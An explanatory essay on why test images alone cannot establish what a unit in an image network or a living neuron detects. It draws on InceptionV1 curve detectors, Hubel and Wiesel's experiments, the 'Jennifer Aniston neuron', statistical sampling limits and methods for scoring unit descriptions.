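# Why test images cannot establish what a unit detects, and what targeted and synthetic stimuli add

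## Units, stimuli and what it means to detect something

Researchers who want to know how a visual system works, in a computer or in an animal, often study one small element at a time. They show the system many images, record how strongly the element responds to each, and look at the images that produce the strongest responses. If those images are all clocks, the element may detect clocks, but it may instead detect circles, any curved edge about the size of a clock's rim, short lines arranged around a centre, or some other feature that clocks share and that has no name. In a similar real case, clocks make up many of the images that most strongly activate one element of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The researchers who studied that element at length concluded that it detects curves.

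### Units and their activations

A unit is a single element of a visual system whose response a researcher can measure. Its activation is a number for how strongly it responds to an input.

The simplest unit is the artificial neuron, which multiplies each output from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. In InceptionV1, it passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and researchers then treat all the neurons that share those weights, called a channel, as one unit. A unit can also be a combination of neurons. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that the meaningful elements of a network are directions, or weighted sums of the neurons in a layer, and that a single neuron is often but not always a good enough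 stand-in for one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studies directions that a second, smaller network has learned to pick out.

In a brain, the unit is a living neuron and the activation is its firing rate, the number of electrical impulses per second that a fine electrode picks up. A neuron fires even when there is nothing to see, and its response to the same stimulus varies, so experimenters repeat each stimulus and average the responses. The experiments in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* involved six epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains in preparation for surgery. For each familiar person, the patients were presented with three pictures, the written name and the spoken name, thirty times each, whereas many earlier experiments used six repetitions. One neuron fired at an average of 3.65 impulses per second before the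 stimuli and 14.19 in response to those related to the actor Jackie Chan. A network needs no repetition, because the same image gives the same activation every time, and it can process a whole photograph collection in the time a patient takes to look at a few dozen pictures.

A stimulus is any input that a researcher uses to measure a unit's activation. The test set is the finite collection of stimuli on which researchers have measured that activation.

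### From preferred stimuli to top-activating images

The standard method in visual neuroscience, searching for the stimulus that a cell responds to most strongly, came from an accidental discovery. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled how he and Torsten Wiesel spent about a month in 1958 projecting spots and rings of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats while recording from the visual cortex. Spots worked well on retinal cells, but the cortical cells hardly responded. After three or four fruitless hours with one cell, they were pushing a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector when the cell began to fire rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only when that line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

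Hubel and Wiesel (1959) gave the first full account in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They based their findings on 45 units in 24 cats and observed each unit for two to nine hours. One unit responded weakly to a small round spot in the middle of its receptive field (the patch of retina from which light can influence the cell) and did not respond to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light drove it strongly, but the same slit had no effect when horizontal. They mapped the field with spots and slits and found that light on a vertical strip in the centre excited the cell, while light on either side inhibited it. Only a vertical slit could therefore fill the strip without also lighting the inhibitory areas. Their stimuli were mostly slits, spots and simple boundaries between light and dark, and they warned that so small a sample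 of cells might have missed other types.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, draw a direct line from this experiment to current practice with artificial networks, where the collection of slits and spots has given way to a large collection of photographs and the search is automatic. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) put the procedure into a formula:

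$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of images, $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer for image $x$, and $e_i$ selects unit $i$'s activation from that list. The formula finds the image that activates the unit most strongly. In practice, researchers look at several images with the highest activations and try to name what they have in common. For one unit, these were handwritten zeros, fives and sixes, and researchers labelled the shared feature a lower round stroke.

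Researchers choose how many images to look at largely by habit. Nguyen and colleagues describe using the top nine as common practice and point out that all nine may show only one of several kinds of image to which the unit responds. Partly for this reason, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* divides the range from zero to a unit's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and draws images at random from each. The sample therefore includes images that activate the unit weakly or moderately, as most images that activate it do.

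### Four claims inside "this unit detects clocks"

Someone who has looked at the images and says the unit detects clocks may mean any of four things. Let $a(x)$ be the activation that image $x$ produces, and let $\theta$ be the level above which the researcher counts a response as strong.

1. Clocks excite the unit: an image of a clock typically gives $a(x) > \theta$.
2. The clock itself does this, and not something that accompanies clocks: take the clock away, leave everything else as it was, and $a(x)$ falls.
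3. The unit responds to clocks in all their variations: every image that contains a clock gives $a(x) > \theta$.
4. Nothing else excites the unit: every image that gives $a(x) > \theta$ contains a clock.

The easiest of these claims to establish is that clocks excite the unit, but a row of top-activating clocks is not quite enough. The row includes only images that scored high, so any clocks that scored low are missing. The researcher has to collect clocks without first looking at their activations, then compare the unit's responses to them with its responses to other pictures.

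It is harder to tell whether the clock itself is responsible, because photographs usually show several things together. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture alone cannot show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The glass slide in Hubel's story had both a dot and an edge, and the experimenters had been attending to the dot. The same problem arises in human recordings. In Scientific American's *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, a neuron responds to a photograph of the footballer Diego Maradona, but it could be responding to the man, the green turf, the colours of the Argentine team, the suggestion of movement in his posture or the ball. The article's remedy is to show many more pictures of Maradona with different backgrounds, clothes and postures. This tests only the features that vary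 between pictures. If he has the same mop of dark hair in all of them, the neuron could still be responding to the hair. For the clock unit, a researcher would want to show square clocks, clock faces without hands, and plain discs of the same size and brightness. A strong response to the plain discs would count heavily against the idea that the unit detects clocks.

Testing the claim about all variations requires a wide range of clocks, including difficult cases such as wristwatches, station clocks, a clock half hidden by a door, digital displays and line drawings. Units that look convincing on the images that activate them most strongly can do badly on this test. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines a unit in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Monarch butterflies so dominate the unit's strongest images that it counts as a butterfly detector on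 a standard measure. Yet 72 of the Monarch images (5.8%) give it an activation of exactly zero, and the rest are spread over the whole range up to the maximum of 95.

The claim that only clocks excite the unit is different in kind, because it covers every image that is not a clock, and no test set can include more than a tiny fraction of these. To support it, a researcher shows the unit other things, starting with those most likely to excite it (plates, wheels, coins, the full moon) and going on to fur, faces and printed text. Each image that draws no response rules out one candidate. Such testing can refute the claim, for example with one strong response to a bicycle wheel, but cannot prove it, since the images left untested could show anything other than a clock. Testing whether the unit responds to all variations of clocks also leaves images untested, but the researcher knows that those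 are clocks and can think of ways in which clocks differ.

A neuron that responds selectively can easily be mistaken for one that responds to only one thing. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that neurons in this region, which is important for memory, respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures that experimenters present. In a session with twelve pictures, one such neuron produced 45% of its impulses in response to a picture of Stonehenge. That is good evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to Stonehenge than to the other eleven pictures, but it doesn't show how the neuron would respond to anything else. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes the most famous neuron of this type, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to various pictures of the actress but not when she stood next to Brad Pitt. It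 also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston. Aniston's presence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a response. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* acknowledges that nobody can test such cells with every possible concept.

Researchers can make a weaker claim instead. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that certain units of InceptionV1 detect curves, but still allow that a second kind of stimulus might make these units fire. They claim only that any such stimulus must be rare or produce weaker activations.

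How low a unit's false response rate must be depends on how common the concept is in the images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes a unit that responds to every test image with mountains and bushes and to only 25% of the images without them, and concludes that its activation predicts mountains and bushes with relatively high certainty. But if one photograph in fifty showed mountains and bushes, then out of a thousand photographs the unit would respond to all twenty of those and to 245 others, so fewer than one in ten of its responses would be correct. A stricter threshold $\theta$ can reduce the false responses, but it can also make the unit miss some photographs that do show mountains and bushes. The same trade-off applies to defending the clock unit as a clock detector by counting only its very strongest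 responses.

### The domain of a claim

Any claim about "every image" needs a domain, the set of inputs it covers. Among everyday photographs, the clock unit might respond only to clocks, yet it might also respond strongly to a computer-generated pattern of concentric rings. It would then be a clock detector for photographs but not for all possible pixel patterns. Random sampling can estimate how often the claim about photographs fails, but there is no comparable way to test the claim about all possible inputs.

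Even a modest change of domain can affect whether a unit responds. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, a unit labelled "crosswalk" did not respond to some crosswalk images from a web search. Most of those images were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, the image collection the paper compares them with. In animals, the domain includes the condition of the eye as well as the picture. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, noted that they had not studied any units in dark-adapted cats. The right domain depends on the purpose. A trigger that occurs in no photograph matters to a person who expects somebody to try to fool the network, but not to one who only wants to predict how it will treat holiday photos.

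The "nothing else" claim can fail even on ordinary photographs, because some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. Olah and colleagues describe a unit of InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a common factor and found none. The unit responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts as separate things. This problem differs from that of a circle detector mislabelled as a clock detector, where the label is too narrow and a broader one would fix it. With a polysemantic unit, "clocks" could accurately describe one thing it responds to, and the top nine images could all be clocks, while the next ninety included something that looks nothing like a clock.

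Researchers disagree about how to account for the images they have not shown a unit. Some think natural images, such as ordinary photographs, are the right test, while others prefer to synthesise the images that the unit responds to most strongly. Others think stimuli should be built to test a stated hypothesis about the unit, and a fourth group thinks stimuli are never enough without knowledge of the unit's wiring.

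## Why no finite set of images settles the question

No test set can include every image without a clock, so anyone who claims that only clocks excite a unit must generalize from tested images to untested ones. This requires an assumption about the unit or the images that the test results alone cannot provide.

### Counting the images

Many image networks take in colour pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. Each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue, so a picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and each number can take 256 levels. The number of possible pictures is

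$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

A computer that had tested a million images per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²³ by now.

Nearly all of these pictures look like television static, and a researcher may reasonably ignore them. But there are still too many meaningful scenes to test. Suppose there are 10,000 types of object and every scene contains four different ones. That gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and testing one picture of each would take about 13 years at a million images a second. If every object could appear in ten positions and three sizes, each combination would have 810,000 versions, and the test would take about 11 million years even if the lighting never varied.

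Recordings from living neurons are too short to test every type of object, even one at a time. In the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" experiments, described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had about half an hour per session, enough to show about 90 pictures six times each. At that rate, showing one picture of each of 10,000 types of object six times would take 56 hours of continuous viewing. Recording conditions sometimes changed within a few hours, so the team could not count on recording from the same neuron for that long.

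None of this would matter if the tested images fixed how the unit responds to the rest.

### Many rules for the same results

They do not fix it, and stimuli that vary in only one property are enough to show why. Take a plain disc with a diameter of $x$ centimetres. A researcher tests the diameters $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and finds a rule $f(x)$ that matches every activation. Now consider another rule:

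$$g(x) = f(x) + k\,(x-x_1)^2(x-x_2)^2\cdots(x-x_n)^2$$

At each tested diameter one bracket is zero, so $g$ and $f$ give the same activation. At every other diameter no bracket is zero, so the two rules disagree whenever $k \neq 0$.

Suppose the researcher tests discs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, gets no activation from any of them, and concludes that the unit ignores discs, so $f(x) = 0$. At 2.5 centimetres the product of the squared brackets is about 0.32, so with $k = 100$ the other rule, $g$, gives an activation of about 32, although it matches all four tests. Different values of $k$ give different activations, so infinitely many rules match. Testing a disc of 2.5 centimetres would eliminate nearly all of these, but adding a fifth bracket to the construction would give infinitely many rules that match all five tests. Measuring how steeply the activation rises or falls at the tested diameters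 would not help either, because the squares make the slopes of $g$ and $f$ equal there.

The construction also works for pictures if the squared distance between two pictures, summed over all 150,528 values, replaces $(x - x_i)^2$. Digital pictures, unlike diameters, are finite in number, but this makes little difference. If there are $N$ possible pictures and the unit can only be on or off, $2^{N-n}$ rules still agree with any $n$ tests. Since $N$ is roughly $10^{362{,}507}$, subtracting even a billion tests leaves it practically unchanged.

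The argument proves only that rival rules exist, not that they are probable, and a neuroscientist could fairly object that no brain or network is likely to follow a rule as contrived as $g$. But rival rules can be ordinary. The InceptionV1 unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. On a test set without cars, "cats" and "cats or cars" fit its activations equally well, though the second description is more accurate.

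### Assuming that similar stimuli give similar activations

The natural way to exclude erratic rules is to assume that the activation never changes abruptly. Suppose the stimuli vary in $d$ properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two stimuli be their largest difference in any one property. The assumption is then that the activation changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If an untested stimulus is at a distance $r$ from the nearest tested one, the researcher can predict that both produce the same activation, with an error of at most $Lr$.

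To keep the error below a chosen limit $e$, the researcher needs a tested stimulus within $e/L$ of every possible one. A grid with steps of $2e/L$ achieves this. It has $L/2e$ points along each property, and in total about

$$\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^{d}$$

Let $L = 10$ and $e = 0.1$. The steps are then 0.02 wide, and each property needs 50 points. Testing one property takes 50 tests, and testing two together takes 2,500. Ten properties need about 10¹⁷ tests, which would take about 3,100 years at a million tests a second. If the properties are the 150,528 values of a picture, the number of tests has 255,743 digits.

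A finite test can settle the question for stimuli that vary in very few ways. For example, measuring a neuron's response to slits of light at fifty orientations may produce a tuning curve that leaves little doubt about the orientations in between. But the curve applies only to slits of that length, width and brightness, and gives no information about how the neuron responds to faces.

Tests also cannot establish $L$. They can show that the activation reaches a certain rate of change, but not that it never changes faster, since a narrow spike could lie between two grid points. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on $L$ from the weights of an artificial network, but they cannot do this for a neuron in a patient's brain. Even for an artificial network, the limit is often far too high to be useful, and using it means relying on the network's wiring as well as its responses.

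### What random sampling guarantees

A researcher who gives up on "every image" and asks how often the unit responds can do much better. Let $p$ be the proportion of images in some large collection that excite the unit strongly. If the researcher draws $n$ of them independently and at random, the probability that none excites it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

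because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a run of $n$ images without a single response would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore give $3/n$ as the upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. For 50,000 images it is 6 in 100,000.

This guarantee holds however many images are possible, and it doesn't require the activation to change smoothly. Suppose the clock unit responds strongly to none of 50,000 random photographs without clocks, that one photograph in a thousand in the collection shows a clock, and that the unit responds strongly to every one of those. Among 100,000 photographs, it would respond strongly to about 100 with clocks and, at the upper limit, to 6 without, so at least 94% of its strong responses would be to clocks. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict how the unit will respond to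 more photographs of this kind.

The limit still allows many exceptions. In a collection of a billion photographs, 6 in 100,000 is 60,000 photographs, and these could all show the same thing, such as a bicycle wheel from a certain angle. The limit also applies only to the collection the researcher sampled, and what a unit seems to detect can change when researchers switch to another collection.

The evidence is weaker still if researchers count ten photographs of the same street as ten independent draws, or test many units and report only those that look most selective. Out of 1,000 units that each respond to 6 in every 100,000 images, about 50 will, by chance, respond to none in a sample of 50,000, and a researcher could mistake those 50 for perfectly selective units.

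### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The neuron that became famous for responding to Jennifer Aniston gave a clean result on a small test set. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues were looking for neurons that respond to a particular person or object however it appears. They usually began with a morning screening session, in which they showed the patient an average of 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after interviewing the patient. They quickly analysed the recordings, and in a later session showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had drawn a response. They counted a response only if the median over six presentations was at least two impulses and more than five standard deviations above the neuron's background activity.

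A neuron in one patient's left hippocampus was tested with 87 pictures. Seven showed Jennifer Aniston alone, and the neuron responded to all seven, averaging 4.85 impulses between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared. In the 0.7 seconds before a picture, it averaged only 0.02 impulses. None of the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt, produced a statistically significant response. A single threshold on the neuron's response could separate the seven pictures from the other 80 without error.

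If the 80 pictures had been drawn at random from everything the patient could recognise, the upper limit on the neuron's response rate would be about 3.7%. In a person who recognises 10,000 things, the neuron could then respond to some 370 others. But the team did not choose the pictures at random. They favoured familiar subjects and repeated many of them, so a typical testing session covered about 14 people or objects in several views each, plus single pictures of others.

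When the team tested the neuron again the next day with many more pictures related to Aniston, it also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow. Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch recalled this in Scientific American and conceded that they cannot rule out triggers they did not show. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already written that they could explore only "a tiny portion of stimulus space", and Khamsi (2005), in *Jennifer Aniston strikes a nerve*, reported that the team thought such cells probably respond to a range of other items.

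The researchers also doubted that the neuron was devoted to Aniston because they had found it so easily. If a neuron responds to only one of 10,000 things, 94 random pictures have less than a 1% chance of including that thing. Choosing pictures that mean something to the patient improves the odds, but finding such neurons repeatedly in short sessions still suggests that each responds to several things.

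Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They defined a neuron's sparseness $a$ as the proportion of stimuli to which it responds, and started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ responses to $S$ pictures, the probability density for $a$ becomes

$$p(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

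For a neuron that stays silent through 100 pictures, this puts $a$ below 2.9% with 95% probability, which is almost exactly the $3/n$ limit. One neuron therefore provides little information, so the study combined the neurons recorded in each session and averaged over 34 sessions with 11 patients, 1,425 units in all. The best estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.54% of stimuli, with a 95% probability that the figure is below 1.4%. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so the typical neuron would respond to 50 to 150 different things.

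This number depends on several assumptions. The true figure could be considerably lower, because the pictures were familiar and because many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session and so go uncounted. It could also be higher, because some of the silent neurons in the sample may have had nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the silent neurons raised the estimate to 0.9%. The model also gives every neuron the same sparseness, which doesn't fit the recordings very well. It predicted about 16 responsive units per session, each responding to 1.3 pictures on average, but there were about 8, each responding to at least two.

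Later estimates are smaller. Zimmer's *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?* reports an estimate of a few dozen images per neuron. In Scientific American, the researchers suggest that a concept activates at most a million or so of the billion neurons in the region, and possibly 10 or 100 times fewer. With 100,000 neurons for each of 10,000 concepts, the average neuron would respond to one concept. A neuron could therefore plausibly have dozens of triggers, but the estimates don't rule out much more selective neurons.

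The same doubt applies to neurons that stay silent. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. Any of the silent units might also have responded if the experimenters had shown the right concept.

### Grandmother cells and lookalikes

These findings revived an old argument about "grandmother cells". The name comes from a story the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students in 1969, in which a surgeon removes all the neurons for a patient's mother and then looks for those for the grandmother. In the strict sense, a grandmother cell responds to one person or thing and nothing else. Most neuroscientists doubt that such cells exist, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that his colleagues had dismissed them too soon. Quian Quiroga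 and Kreiman (2010) replied to his interpretation of the recordings in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. According to Zimmer, Bowers was struck that anyone could find a neuron that responds to one face out of a hundred, and he accepted that a grandmother cell could respond weakly to related things.

Proponents can also widen the label. After the Kudrow result, the neuron might be a detector of the two blonde women in *Friends*. Another neuron responded to Luke Skywalker and then to Yoda, so it might detect Jedi. Such labels lead to different predictions: a neuron for Jedi should respond to Obi-Wan Kenobi. The choice between them is therefore more than the matter of words that Scientific American takes it to be. A researcher who widens the label only after finding each new trigger never risks being wrong, but also predicts nothing. The mere possibility that no further trigger exists doesn't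 help the proponents. *The Value of Failure in Science*, which uses grandmother cells as its case study, considers empirical possibility too weak a criterion of success.

Even when a neuron has several known triggers, researchers can disagree about what connects them. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found 155 neurons that responded selectively to identity, 53 to one person and 102 to several. They used a face-recognition network to arrange the photographs by appearance alone. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people the neuron responded to fell within one region of that arrangement. They concluded that these neurons respond to a kind of face rather than to people the patient associates with each other.

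Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) dispute this in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. They object that each photograph appeared only once, that the criterion for a response was weak, and that the neurons fired too late for visual perception. They also describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who hardly look alike but both fought Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, and that did not respond to Stallone. One such neuron is not grounds for dismissing the other 42, and Cao and colleagues report that the regions predicted responses to new faces, which a chance pattern would not do. But their own classification shows why the dispute is hard to end. Of the 62 neurons they sorted by both criteria, 16 fitted only the account based on looks, 6 fitted only the one based on association, and 21 fitted both. More celebrity photographs of the same sort might never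 show which account is right for those 21, but pictures of unrelated lookalikes, and of close associates who look quite different, could.

### The reply that all science works this way

All science generalises from finite data. Chemists can claim that copper conducts electricity without testing all the copper in the world. A physical law with an extra term like the one in $g(x)$ would fit any set of measurements just as well as the original law, and physicists rightly ignore such terms. If the argument counted against every claim about a unit, it would also count against every law of nature.

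That reply is correct. Our confidence about copper rests on good reasons to think that one piece is like another in whatever matters for conduction, not on the number of samples tested. Researchers who study a unit need a comparable reason to think that the untested images are like the tested ones, and past results give them no grounds to assume it. A unit with clocks among the images that activated it most strongly turned out to detect curves, and the most famous neuron in the field, which had seemed to respond to only one actress, was found the next day to respond to a second.

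The assumptions a researcher must defend depend on the claim. Predicting responses to more photographs from the same source requires only a fair random sample. A claim about every orientation of a slit requires a limit on how abruptly the activation can change as the slit rotates. Ruling out a trigger that no sample contains requires stronger knowledge of which response rules the unit could follow, perhaps from its wiring. The theorems on what a unit's preferred images can reveal depend on the same kind of assumption. Researchers can check some of these assumptions. A sample from a different photograph collection shows whether the response rate carries over, and extra measurements between grid points may reveal a jump that the grid missed.

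## The view that natural images are the right test

A network that sorts photographs is trained on labelled photographs and then used on more photographs. An animal's visual system likewise developed among natural scenes. Those who favour natural images conclude that an explanation of a unit should capture how it behaves on them. A pattern of concentric rings may excite the clock unit, but if such a pattern never appears in a photograph, the response never affects a decision, and a description of the unit can leave it out.

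This view also has practical advantages. Researchers can use a random sample of photographs to put an upper limit on how often the unit responds to something unexpected, whereas a random sample of all possible pixel patterns would be almost entirely static. Success is also easy to define. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a good explanation as an approximation, in terms people understand, of the rule that turns an input into an activation. Researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict the unit's activations on photographs not used to write it. Photographs may also be more useful to people. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which photographs could help people predict a unit's responses more than synthetic images did.

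### Beyond the top images

Many automatic methods, like many human readers, use only the top-activating images. MILAN, which writes descriptions of units, uses the top 15, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches units with words, uses about 100.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each of 50,000 photographs, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated the share that came from the images with the highest activations.

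| Top-activating images included | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for almost none of the total. So anyone who prefers natural images because the unit operates on them has a reason to look far beyond the top of the ranking.

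Natural images can be sampled at every level of activation, as the study of missing curve detectors did. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range into eight intervals and plotted the proportion of images from each category in each interval. ResNet-50's unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations its images show dogs and similar animals, which someone looking only at the top images would miss. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout, with different types of bird at different levels, so the label "birds" still fits the wider sample.

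Oikarinen and Weng describe the whole range at once by writing a unit's activation as a weighted sum of concepts. For unit 136, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They choose the concepts and weights on 70% of the photographs and use another 20% for the final test. In that test, a separate image-and-text model estimates how likely each concept is to be present. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. On ResNet-50, MILAN's descriptions averaged 0.09, CLIP-Dissect's 0.19 and the weighted sums up to 0.38. Even the weighted sums therefore leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

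Weak responses can be hard to interpret. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) introduces a method that labels several ranges of activation separately. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) compared such ranges and found that masking the activations in a lower range changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. But some of the labels named only colours and backgrounds, such as "Sky OR Blue", and most units shared them, so these labels do not distinguish those units from one another.

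### Network Dissection

People can disagree about what they see in images, and they cannot inspect thousands of images for every unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a labelled dataset called Broden. It covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and for most concepts people have marked exactly which pixels show the concept.

Because a unit has an activation at each position in a picture, every picture yields a map of activations. The method has four steps:

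1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the area where the activation reaches the threshold.
3. Compare that area with the area labelled as showing a concept, such as a clock.
4. Repeat this for every concept and give the unit the label with the highest score.

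The score is the intersection over union, the area that the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If $M(x)$ is the unit's active area in picture $x$ and $L(x)$ is the labelled area, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

For example, a clock might fill a 3 × 3 block of squares in a picture divided into a 5 × 5 grid, while the unit is active in a block of the same size one square to the right. The blocks share 6 squares and together cover 9 + 9 − 6 = 12, so the score is 6/12 = 0.5. If the unit is also active in 9 squares of a second picture, which has no clock, the intersection stays at 6 but the union grows to 21, and the score falls to 6/21, or about 0.29.

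Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient cut-off. In the first picture alone, two blocks that touched only at one corner square would score 1/17, or 0.06, and pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown as examples score no more than 0.3 and that only a small fraction of units in the most interpretable network exceed 0.04. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. If a unit can be active at only 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers 5% of the area cannot score above about 0.1, even if every active position lies on it. A low score therefore doesn't prove a label wrong, though a score just above 0.04 is only weak evidence for it.

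Human raters gave the labels moderate support. They saw 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from the dataset. Such a unit may also receive the nearest available label. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

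### Descriptions that predict activations

Language models have removed the need for a fixed list of labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues applied language models to sparse autoencoders in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few for each input. Researchers treat each direction as a unit and hope it will stand for a single concept, even where the original neurons are polysemantic.

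To score a unit, they pick the ten images that activate it most. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over every image. A language model receives the captions for five of the images, along with the unit's activation in each square, and writes a description of what the active squares have in common. It then receives captions for the other five top images and five random ones, without the activations, and uses its description to predict the activation in each square. The unit's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

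The study covered 27 combinations of autoencoder type, image network and image collection. The autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 89% of the variance in the original activations, but the average description score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction therefore did not guarantee units that people could understand. The scores did depend on the captions' content, since shuffling the captions reduced one average from 0.35 to about −0.01.

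In a small survey, people did the same task for two units, which the language model had described as "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues also warn that captions discard visual information. A low score may therefore result from errors by the captioning model or the language model, and be weak evidence about the unit.

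A high score can also mislead, because a description can be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that responds only to pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
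| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anyone who checks a description only against the activating images will find that "animal" fits as well as "pet". Adding a few random images helps little if the concept is rare. Suppose a unit responds to one photograph in 500, and its description fits those photographs and an equal number of others. Five random photographs have about a 1% chance of including one of the others, so the mistake will usually go unnoticed.

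Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by randomly doubling the number of images that a correct description was supposed to fit. With images drawn evenly from the dataset, the correlation score fell for 99.9% of units, as it should. When half the images were top-ranked and half were random, it fell for only 60%. Chiaburu and colleagues use the same half-and-half mixture. Their method partly guards against overly broad descriptions because it also scores the inactive squares within the top images, but they report that the most common terms in their descriptions were rather generic.

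Human raters can judge descriptions across the whole dataset, but this is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check every image for one description would cost about $600. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images. If a concept appears in one photograph in a thousand, a single rater would therefore report it in about 130 photographs that lack it for every one that contains it. The study showed raters mainly the images that a cheaper model predicted would be informative, corrected mathematically for this uneven selection, and combined several ratings of each image. This reduced the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. The weighted sums of concepts scored best overall, ahead of newer descriptions by language models.

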